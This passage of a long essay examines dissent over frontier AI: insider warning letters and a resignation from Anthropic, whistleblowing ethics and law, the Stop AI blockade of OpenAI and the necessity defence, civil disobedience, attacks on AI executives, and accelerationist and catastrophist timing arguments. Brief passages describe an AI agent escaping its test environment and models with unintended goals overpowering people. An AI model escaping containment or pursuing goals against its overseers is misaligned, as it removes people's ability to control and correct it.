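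*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was a much larger and milder letter. It launched with 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories asked the American government to back international work on technical methods and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

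The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* and Willison report that the signatories included Amodei, two of his co-founders and Pachocki. When the boss has signed, signing takes less courage and is weaker evidence of dissent. The companies also gave up nothing through the request, since none of them had to slow down until somebody had built the tools. Even so, it was useful for legislators to know that more than a thousand insiders had now said in public that the industry had no way to slow down together.

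### Why a warning needs less permission

A warning seems to need less permission than an action because it leaves the decision with other people. Congress and the companies can hear Coxon out and carry on as before if he is wrong, but if a company mistakenly releases a dangerous model, others may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

It also makes the unilateralist's curse less harmful, though not less common. Suppose 5,000 people work on advanced AI, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming alarmed enough to resign publicly even if the danger is slight. The chance that at least one will resign is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%, so one resignation is weak evidence of danger. But a mistaken warner, unlike a mistaken builder, does not decide for everyone, because the audience can ask the warner's colleagues whether they agree. This is why Hubinger's and Marks's replies were more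 informative than the original post, although colleagues may share the same mistake.

Employees promise confidentiality, and a warning can break that promise. A company needs to discuss customers' data and security flaws in private, and colleagues speak more frankly when they trust one another. But the public never agreed to these promises, and a contract between an employee and a company is a poor reason to keep people from learning about a danger to their lives. Coxon revealed little confidential information. He wrote that senior people express more fear in private than in the press, but he named none of them and published no documents.

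Disclosing technical details raises a more serious problem. An employee who explained exactly how an AI agent escaped its test environment would help others repeat the escape, much as The Progressive would have helped governments that wanted a hydrogen bomb. Such a disclosure doesn't leave the decision to others in the way a general warning does, because it irreversibly gives some of them a new ability. Coxon disclosed nothing like this, but withholding details made his warnings harder to check. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". An employee can avoid this dilemma by giving the details to a regulator or an outside evaluator and telling the public only the conclusion, provided that somebody is authorised to receive the details.

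A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave people anxious and unsure what to do next. But sociologists who study disasters have found that people panic much less often than officials expect, and anyone who hides a danger to spare people distress also takes away their chance to respond to it. A stronger complaint is that the post was imprecise. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, while Hubinger's estimate covered the ten years from 2026. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Someone who read only the post could conclude that most experts expect to be dead by 2030. A person who warns millions of people about a disaster should tell them how likely it is and by when, even if the figure is a guess.

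Warnings can also speed up the development they warn about. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme. A general who reads that AI will soon be able to hack anything may likewise want it first. In 2026, the companies were already advertising their models' abilities, so Coxon told rivals little that was new. An insider who revealed that a secret method worked would have much more reason to worry about speeding up development.

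### De George's conditions

The American philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known conditions for whistleblowing in the early 1980s, in work on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. He argued that an employee may go public when three conditions are met, and has a duty to do so when two more are also met.

De George's first condition is that the company's product or policy must threaten serious and considerable harm to the public. Human extinction is serious enough, but De George was thinking of defects that engineers could demonstrate in a crash test, whereas Coxon was warning about systems that do not exist yet. If Hubinger's 10% figure is anywhere near right, the condition is easily met, though people who consider the figure baseless will say that it is not.

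The employee must also have raised his concerns with his superiors first. Coxon says he did this at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role there, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. That would meet the requirement for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, which he also accused.

If the superiors do nothing effective, De George requires the employee to exhaust the company's internal procedures, going to the board if necessary. Four months is a short time to do that, and Coxon has not claimed to have gone to the board. But he objected to Anthropic's founding strategy, which its leaders defend in public. An engineer who finds a faulty fuel tank may know something the directors do not. Anthropic's directors already knew that the company was racing to build something it considered dangerous, so appealing to them would probably have been a formality.

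For whistleblowing to be a duty, the employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer. Coxon's case is weakest on this condition. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. His colleagues' replies are good evidence for his claim that AI developers fear their own technology, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, a claim Hubinger did not endorse.

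Finally, the employee must have good reason to think that going public will bring the necessary changes, and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk. Several researchers had already resigned with similar warnings, and the companies had kept going. Coxon could not have known that his post would reach so many people. Under De George's conditions, then, he was probably permitted but not obliged to speak.

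De George's account may also fit Coxon badly, because Coxon exposed no hidden wrongdoing. In a 1996 article, the philosopher Michael Davis objected that whistleblowers seldom prevent much harm, so preventing harm is a poor explanation of why they ought to speak. He based the duty on complicity instead, arguing that employees must reveal what they know if their work would otherwise contribute to serious moral wrongdoing. This is closer to Coxon's own explanation that even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race". But Davis also requires the belief in wrongdoing to be justified and true, so whether his account applies to Coxon still depends on who is right about the danger.

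### Knowledge, complicity and shares

Insiders have seen models that the public has not, and they know which safety methods work. This gives them special standing to testify, but not on every question they raise. A pretraining researcher knows how quickly models are improving but has no special knowledge of whether China would keep an agreement or whether voters would accept slower medical progress in return for safety.

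Coxon also helped build what he condemns. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 2006 that people involved in a wrong may lose the standing to blame others for it, even if what they say is true. A former colleague could fairly ask Coxon why he worked on pretraining for three years before he objected. His past work does not make his evidence less reliable, and participants often know more than other witnesses. But it does give him reason to include himself in his criticism, by writing "we" where he wrote "they".

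Hubinger and Marks's decision to stay is harder to justify. Someone who believes a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone can consistently keep working on it only if he thinks leaving would make things worse. It might, if a less careful person took the job. Coxon's departure was simpler in this respect because his work made models more capable rather than safer.

Critics say that frightening statements from AI companies are advertising, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when Coxon resigned. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he could not profit from a higher valuation. He still holds OpenAI shares, but they give him little reason to exaggerate, since he attacked that company too and the slowdown he wants would probably reduce their value. For employees who have kept their shares, the most credible statements are those that could cost them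 money, such as Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence.

### The Chicago scientists in 1945

Scientists in the American atomic bomb programme had faced the same choice of whether to use official channels or go to the public. In June 1945, a committee at the University of Chicago under the physicist James Franck sent a report to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. The seven members, who included Szilard, argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. They predicted an arms race and thought secrecy could protect America for only a few years. They claimed no authority over policy and described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware.

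A few days later, a panel of four senior physicists advised Stimson that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. Szilard then wrote a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists had signed it by 17 July. The petition went through the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, the head of the programme, who held it until 1 August. Truman was abroad and almost certainly never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

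The two warnings failed in different ways. Officials considered Franck's main proposal and rejected it, as they had the authority to do. Groves kept Szilard's petition from the only person who could act on it. De George's demand that employees exhaust internal channels assumes that their warnings will reach the decision-maker, but one interested official can prevent that, as Groves did.

Going public would have revealed the bomb's existence during a war, so it was not an obvious remedy. The signatories also did not speak for all their colleagues. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 15% wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. AI employees in 2026 had much more freedom than Szilard and less need to rely on one general to pass on a letter, because their technology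 was not secret and their country was not fighting a world war.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has protected some AI employees since January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish or silence staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees may also report violations of the Act. The largest developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and keep those who use it informed.

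These provisions would probably not have covered Coxon. They protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and he worked on pretraining. They also cover only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to investigate, not posts on X. This limit makes some sense, because an attorney general can receive dangerous details without publishing them. But if the attorney general ignores a report, the employee has no protected next step. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive does protect people who go public after official reports have brought no adequate response, or when the danger to the public is imminent, but only if they are reporting breaches of EU law.

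Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under the California law, an employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

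No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. It would protect them if they reported a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. That would fill the gap the 2024 signatories complained about, but the bill is designed for reports to officials and employers, so it probably wouldn't cover a public resignation. New York City's council is also considering giving whistleblowers a share of any fines that follow their reports. This could compensate people for lost careers, but it would also give future whistleblowers a financial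 interest in being believed.

Protecting employees who speak out is a second-best solution. Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public should not have to depend on them to learn that something may be seriously wrong. Inspectors with legal powers would find some problems without anyone having to resign. Until such inspectors exist, employees who act on conscience do part of that work, without pay and inconsistently.

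Grassley tried to speed his bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, he will have to introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The Democrats who will control the new Congress had not yet decided what to do about AI or which committees should handle it.

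## The blockade of OpenAI's office and the necessity defence

People outside the AI companies cannot reveal inside knowledge or withhold their labour, so some have tried to physically obstruct the companies. On 22 February 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI locked the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with a steel chain and sat down in front of them. One member, a retired computer science teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, later argued in court that the threat of human extinction had made the blockade necessary.

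### The chained doors and the trial

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on the development of advanced AI. Before the protest, it announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. One of its founders said through a bullhorn that they would try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI. But KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, notes that the offices were closed that day.

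OpenAI called the police. The San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* says officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, so the officers cited them and removed the chain.

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. They charged other members too, but she was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her defence team had hoped to question Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the dangers of AI. A member of the team served him with a subpoena while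 he was on stage at a theatre, but the court quashed it in December 2025.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her. According to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*, he argued that companies should be required to give rigorous safety guarantees before they develop more capable AI. He thought it more unreasonable to let them create substantial risks for private gain than to require such guarantees.

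The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts in June 2026. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day served counted as two. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

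Kaufmyn, by then 69, went to jail on 14 August. Mishaan planned to challenge the order to stay away from OpenAI, but neither Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence nor IBTimes UK's report of the jailing mentions an appeal against the convictions.

### The six elements of necessity

Defendants in California have to prove this defence themselves. The standard instruction to juries, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), requires them to show that:

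- they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil;
- they had no adequate legal alternative;
- their acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided;
- they actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
- a reasonable person would also have believed this; and
- they did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Kaufmyn could meet some of the requirements of the necessity defence fairly easily. A padlock on a closed office put few people in danger, and she had not helped to build OpenAI's models. She said she believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and her willingness to go to jail suggests she meant it.

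The emergency is much harder to show. On 30 April 2026, a California appeals court rejected a similar claim by Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist who had led several hundred people onto an egg farm to remove suffering hens. Simpson (2026) explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that the judges did not believe Hsiung was responding to an emergency, because he had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian and trained activists well in advance. Stop AI had also planned its blockade, which it announced beforehand, and its members had been blocking OpenAI's doors since October 2024. Courts also do not normally consider a disaster one to three years away to be imminent.

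The requirement that danger be imminent works badly for slow disasters. The legal scholar Paul Robinson gives the example of a ship's crew who discover a slow leak soon after leaving port. The captain refuses to turn back. The ship will not be in danger of sinking for two days, but by then it will be too far out to return. If the crew may mutiny only once the danger is imminent, they will drown. Guido Reichstadter, who put the chain on OpenAI's doors, made a similar point when he said that humanity was being pushed towards a cliff and "no one knows how close that edge is".

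Robinson's example is a good reason not to judge imminence by counting days. But the crew in it can see the leak and know roughly when the port will be out of reach. Reichstadter could show neither. If nobody knows which day is the last chance, every day counts as an emergency, and a court that accepted this reasoning would have to excuse anyone who blocked an AI company on any day for years.

Kaufmyn's claim that she had no legal alternative was somewhat stronger than Hsiung's. He said he had asked the authorities for help dozens of times, but the court faulted him for not using a procedure under which a sworn complaint of animal cruelty obliges a magistrate to issue a search warrant (*The PEOPLE, Plaintiff and Respondent, v. Wayne Hansen HSIUNG, Defendant and Appellant*, Animal Legal & Historical Center, 2026). No such procedure exists for someone who thinks an AI company is endangering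 humanity.

Still, a lawful remedy can exist even when no quick one does. In 1985, another California court refused the defence to people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile factory, because they had not shown that they lacked an adequate alternative. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said the group would turn to San Francisco's legislators, including the board's president, whom she knew from her teaching days. A city board cannot ban superintelligence, but she could have approached it before February 2025. Other opponents have since gone to court. According to *Four Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI* (Ngugi, 2026), four groups filed a lawsuit in November 2026 to freeze the companies' AI capabilities at current levels. They may well lose, but such an order would do far more than blockading an office could.

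California's instruction does not list the likely effect of the act as a separate element, but the word "necessary" implies it, because an act that will not prevent the harm is not needed. Federal courts explicitly require defendants to have reasonably expected a direct causal link between their act and the harm they wanted to avert. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, guidance for federal judges in the western states, calls for an objective assessment, so sincere hope is not enough. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the same court ruled out the defence entirely for people who protest against one policy by breaking some other law, but that ruling does not bind California's courts.

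Stop AI's chain could not have prevented much. The office was closed, so there was little work to interrupt, and OpenAI trains its models in data centres elsewhere. Even if the blockade had closed the company for good, its competitors would have continued. The protest could reduce the risk only if news of it changed people's minds and they then changed the law. That might happen, but it would take a long time, which makes the claim of an emergency still harder to believe.

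### What the jury decided

IBTimes UK reports that the jury rejected Kaufmyn's necessity argument, so the judge had apparently let the jurors consider it. The defence required her to prove every element, and the jurors, who gave no reasons, may have doubted different ones. A juror could have believed everything Russell said about AI and still voted to convict because the office was closed.

Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", and she felt her peers had not understood the danger. But the jurors did not have to decide whether AI might cause human extinction, though Stop AI had promoted the trial as the first time a jury would face that question. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also read too much into the verdict. She called it a "resounding message" against protesters who endanger public safety, but her office's account describes people sitting in front of a chained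 door. The verdict is weak evidence of public opinion on AI, just as the Greenpeace volunteers' acquittal was weak evidence of public opinion on GM crops.

Hsiung's appeal did produce one argument that may help later protesters. The court reversed two of his convictions because he should have been allowed to argue that he honestly, though wrongly, believed that necessity made his actions lawful. Such a mistake could mean he lacked the specific intent those crimes require. Kaufmyn was also convicted of one of them, trespass with intent to interfere with a business. But Hsiung had written opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor, and the argument did not help him with the simpler offence of refusing to leave private property. The Supreme Court of California declined to review the decision or remove it from the published precedents (*Results from the petition conference of 7/29/2026*,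 2026).

### Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience

A protest can be morally justified even if the necessity defence fails in court. In the missile factory case, Judge Clinton White wrote that people might one day regard an unlawful protest as necessary, but only "from a distance", and that until then protesters had to be prepared to bear the consequences.

John Rawls's definition of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) requires it to be public, nonviolent and conscientious. On his account, protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and show respect for the legal system by accepting the consequences of their actions. They may break a law they do not object to, such as the law of trespass, to protest against something else.

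The blockade fits this definition well. Stop AI announced it, carried it out in front of reporters and waited for the police. The advance notice undermined Kaufmyn's claim of an emergency, but it helps her here because it shows that the group was addressing the public rather than trying to catch OpenAI off guard. It is therefore hard for a protest to be both a good example of civil disobedience and a good candidate for the necessity defence.

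Rawls also sets conditions for justified civil disobedience. The protesters should be objecting to a substantial and clear injustice, especially a denial of equal basic liberties. They should already have tried ordinary, good-faith appeals to the majority without success. If many groups have an equally good case for breaking the law, they should show restraint, because the legal system could not survive if all of them acted at once. Even then, Rawls thinks they should consider whether the protest is a sensible way to achieve their aims.

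The requirement of a clear injustice is the main obstacle for Stop AI. NDTV quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying that Kaufmyn could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", but Parks was arrested for defying racial segregation on a bus, an injustice that any passenger could see. Exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent may also be an injustice, but whether OpenAI does so depends on forecasts about which experts disagree. Stop AI's members cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20%, while other researchers think the chance is negligible.

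The group's record of ordinary appeals was also short, since its members began blocking doors the year they founded it. However, other people had been making such appeals for longer, and Rawls does not expect protesters to keep making appeals that are clearly hopeless. Restraint also matters because many groups, including opponents of oil companies, arms manufacturers and abortion clinics, sincerely believe that some business is causing deaths on a huge scale. If sincerity and high stakes were enough to justify chaining doors, any of these groups could do it.

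### Dworkin on nuclear protest

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered a closer parallel in 1983, when protesters in Western Europe were breaking the law to oppose the deployment of American nuclear missiles. In an essay reprinted in *A Matter of Principle* (1985), he distinguishes three reasons for civil disobedience. Some people disobey because their conscience forbids them to do what the law demands, like Northerners before the American Civil War who refused to hand over escaped slaves. Others oppose a policy that is unjust to a minority, as civil rights protesters did. And some think the majority has made a foolish or dangerous choice that will harm everyone, including the majority. Dworkin put most of the protests against nuclear missiles in this last group.

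Dworkin also distinguishes two ways disobedience can work. Protesters may persuade the majority by making it listen to arguments it has ignored. Or they may make a policy so burdensome that the majority gives it up, even though it still thinks the policy is right. Dworkin allows that people fighting an injustice may sometimes use this kind of pressure, because a majority has no right to treat a minority unjustly. But people who merely think a policy unwise usually accept that the majority is entitled to decide such questions, so they have trouble explaining why a minority that has lost the argument should get its way by making the policy too burdensome.

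Stop AI mainly objects to a policy it considers dangerous rather than unjust, since a disaster would kill the executives of AI companies along with everyone else. Reichstadter has spoken of reclaiming "our integrity", but nobody had ordered him to build AI, so an appeal to integrity better suits an engineer who refuses to train a model. The group could reply that the risk is also unjust, because a few companies take it for profit and impose it on children and foreigners who cannot vote on American policy. This is a good reply, but it depends on the danger being real, whereas civil rights protesters did not need a forecast to show that segregation was unjust.

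It is less clear whether the blockade was meant to persuade or to raise OpenAI's costs. Kaufmyn and her co-defendants readily admitted that they had prevented business operations, and the founder with the bullhorn said that this was the aim. Yet Reichstadter later pointed to the attention the blockades had attracted "around the world", and a blockade on a Saturday costs a company very little. If the purpose was persuasion, Dworkin's objection is much weaker. But it is then harder to explain why the protesters blocked the office instead of staying on the sidewalk, except that arrests attract reporters.

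The arrest attracted few news outlets at first, and only Gazetteer SF attended the group's press conference on the first day of the trial. The jailing drew more coverage, with reports from news organisations in Britain and India. But Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a few weeks later, which broke no law, reached far more people than the arrest or the jailing.

### Two replies to Dworkin

The protesters' best reply to Dworkin is that a private company decided to build AGI and, as Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal argue, no electorate has authorised it. Obstructing OpenAI therefore does not overrule voters in the way that obstructing a missile base might, since elected governments had agreed to deploy the missiles in Europe.

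That removes part of Dworkin's objection, but it doesn't give Stop AI the right to decide instead. No majority has voted for a permanent ban either, and legislatures did pass the trespass laws that the protesters broke. If a blockade became so disruptive that OpenAI gave up, the public still wouldn't have made the decision. The reply is stronger for protesters who demand a vote than for those who demand a particular result. A group that promised to unchain the doors as soon as Congress held hearings on superintelligence would be using pressure to start a democratic decision, and would have to accept the outcome if Congress let the companies continue.

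Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She argues that the reasons philosophers give for obeying the law, such as the duty to help someone in serious danger when we can do so without unreasonable risk or sacrifice, can also require people to break it. She also argues that disobedience can be justified even when it isn't the open and polite kind Rawls described, and she defends some secret or disruptive acts, such as leaking evidence of government wrongdoing or smuggling refugees to safety.

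Kaufmyn's defence of the blockade resembles this argument. "Imagine if you believed that, as I do," she said of the risk of extinction, and asked what her listeners would do. Most people would agree that they ought to do something, but a duty to rescue requires doing something that helps. Someone who sees a swimmer drowning should throw a rope, even if they have to trespass on a pier to get it. Blocking the road to the beach to make the council hire lifeguards is a political campaign, and the swimmer's danger does not excuse it in the same way. Delmas's argument therefore supports an employee who leaks proof of a concealed danger better than it supports a sit-in outside a closed office.

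### The hunger strike and the limits of pressure

In autumn 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He demanded that Amodei meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity's existence and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because his body was "beginning to shut down".

He had used such methods for other causes. UnHerd (2026) reports that he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in 2022 and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. This is good evidence that he is willing to suffer for his beliefs, but it does not make his beliefs about AI more likely to be true.

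A hunger strike leaves the company free to carry on, and the striker bears the physical harm. But it still puts pressure on the other side by threatening to make them feel responsible for a death. If Amodei had changed Anthropic's policy to save Reichstadter's life, he would have been responding to pressure rather than evidence. A demand for a meeting is easier to defend in this respect than a demand to end AI development, since Amodei could have met him and still disagreed. The strike came months after the blockade, so Stop AI cannot cite the strike's failure to show that chaining the doors was a last resort.

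Other methods leave people less choice. A blockade stops them from doing something until the police remove it, usually within a few hours. Sabotage destroys their work and may stop them for months, as when activists cut down GM crops. Violence injures or kills people, and threats of violence can frighten employees and critics into silence. A method needs a stronger justification the longer its effects last and the less its targets can do to contest them. Stop AI's chain was a mild form of obstruction because the police could remove it the same day and the protesters stayed to answer for it.

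### Threats and attacks

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that the authorities believed came from one of Stop AI's founders, who had recently left the group. The next day, Stop AI said publicly that he had assaulted another member and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The announcement embarrassed a group that relied on its reputation for nonviolence, but it warned possible victims.

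On 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home. Fortune (2026) reports that the suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors and threatened to burn the building. He had been active on the chat server of Pause AI, a separate group founded in the Netherlands in 2023. Pause AI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. A person's posts in a group's chat are weak evidence that the group shares their plans, although organisers who see threats there should report them.

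Altman published a family photograph, hoping to discourage another attack. According to KQED, he also mentioned an "incendiary" article about him and wrote that someone had warned him it made things more dangerous. Journalists should not have to drop fair criticism of a powerful executive because a reader might become violent. Altman himself has described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us", and nobody should blame him for an attack by someone who took that literally.

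But anti-AI campaigners have to be careful with the language of self-defence. At Stop AI's press conference on the steps of City Hall, shortly before Kaufmyn was due in court, Krueger said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He called for nonviolent action in the same speech, but most people think you may use force against someone holding a gun to your head. Critics sometimes argue that anyone who expected AI to kill everyone would turn to violence, so activists who remain peaceful cannot really believe what they say.

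The critics' argument rests on a bad calculation, because nobody can estimate such a small effect on the chance of human extinction or even tell whether it is good or bad. If someone thinks that an attack on an AI company would lower that chance by one in a million, then with 8 billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives on average, which looks like a powerful reason to attack. But an attack could also discredit everyone who wants AI to slow down and make the companies more secretive. If it raised the chance of extinction by one in a million instead, it would cause 8,000 deaths on average. Other people would soon take over the victims' work, so the attack would certainly harm the victims for a speculative benefit.

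The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because if everyone who fears AI may decide alone whether to use violence, the most confident and least careful of them will decide for the rest. Delmas's defence of disruptive protest doesn't justify violence either, since she requires people who resist injustice to respect others' basic interests in life and bodily safety. The legal requirement of an imminent threat seems too strict for a peaceful sit-in, but it is much easier to defend for violence, because without it people could claim a right to kill based on a forecast.

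## Whether accelerationists and catastrophists should meet the same tests

Wynd Kaufmyn helped to blockade OpenAI because she believed AI might soon kill everyone. She is a catastrophist, someone who thinks a technology may well cause disaster and should be slowed or stopped. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, is an accelerationist, someone who thinks faster technological development is good and delay is the greater harm. He believes slowing AI down will kill people. Each has a reason to think that waiting for everyone's agreement would lead to deaths.

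### The lives lost to delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He expects AI to help find cures and to prevent car crashes, pandemics and deaths from friendly fire. His list of techno-optimism's "patron saints" begins with two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement that started in 2022. These founders present the growth of intelligence as a physical tendency that nobody can stop. That view is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's warning, which assumes that people can delay AI.

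"Murder" is too broad a charge for delaying AI. By the same standard, an investor who funds a social network instead of cancer research is a murderer, and so is a builder who raises the chance of extinction by hurrying. A more careful version of the argument is only that delay has victims, even if nobody can name them. The number of victims depends partly on what is holding treatments up. If the main obstacles are clinical trials and a shortage of hospitals, a year's delay in AI might delay a cure by much less than a year.

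In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, makes a case for speed. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal disease than playing Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then raises average life expectancy if:

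(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. That figure depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Because the model compares average years of life, launching comes out ahead even at a 96% risk that everyone would die that day. The remaining 4% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 56 years on average. Bostrom then presents more cautious models that account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He counts only people alive now. Counting future generations would usually favour more caution, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a delay of a few years would not.

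In an online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and predicted that people would still quote it to support acceleration. Another commenter defended examining one part of ethics at a time without claiming that it settles the matter. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not imply any particular policy.

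Bostrom compares a launch to a single operation on 8 billion patients who want different things. He notes that old, sick or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people. There is therefore no single best date that a developer could choose on everyone's behalf.

### The case from extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Companies train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, so nobody directly chooses its goals. A model can behave well in training and still have goals its developers did not intend. If such a model became far more capable than people, it could take the resources they need to live, and they could not stop it. Developers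 could not learn from this failure, as engineers normally do, because nobody would survive it.

By Bostrom's account, Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. In a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an agreement, not encouraging readers to attack data centres. But a country that never joined the agreement would not have consented to the airstrike either.

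The catastrophists' strongest point is that developers lack control over a model's goals, which many AI developers admit. The further claim that this makes extinction nearly certain is much more open to dispute. A superintelligence might have goals that allow people to survive, or developers might find better ways to control those goals while models are still weak enough to contain.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why extreme estimates deserve suspicion. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Let *A* mean that the argument is sound and *X* that the disaster happens. The full probability is:

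P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a company calculates a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its reasoning is flawed. If the real chance of catastrophe would then be one in a thousand, the risk from flawed reasoning alone is one in a million, which is a thousand times what the company calculated.

Ord and colleagues were concerned with very small probabilities, and tested their idea on risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider. The formula also lowers very high probabilities. If Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall probability is about 72%, which is still terrible but far from certainty.

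### Weighing delay against haste

In Bostrom's timing model, safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, but people keep dying during the wait. The best launch date is when the safety gained by waiting longer no longer outweighs the additional deaths. The table shows the delays his formula gives for three initial risks, assuming research reduces the remaining risk by a tenth or by half each year.

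| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2 years and 7 months |
| 50% | 9 years and 4 months | 3 years and 11 months |

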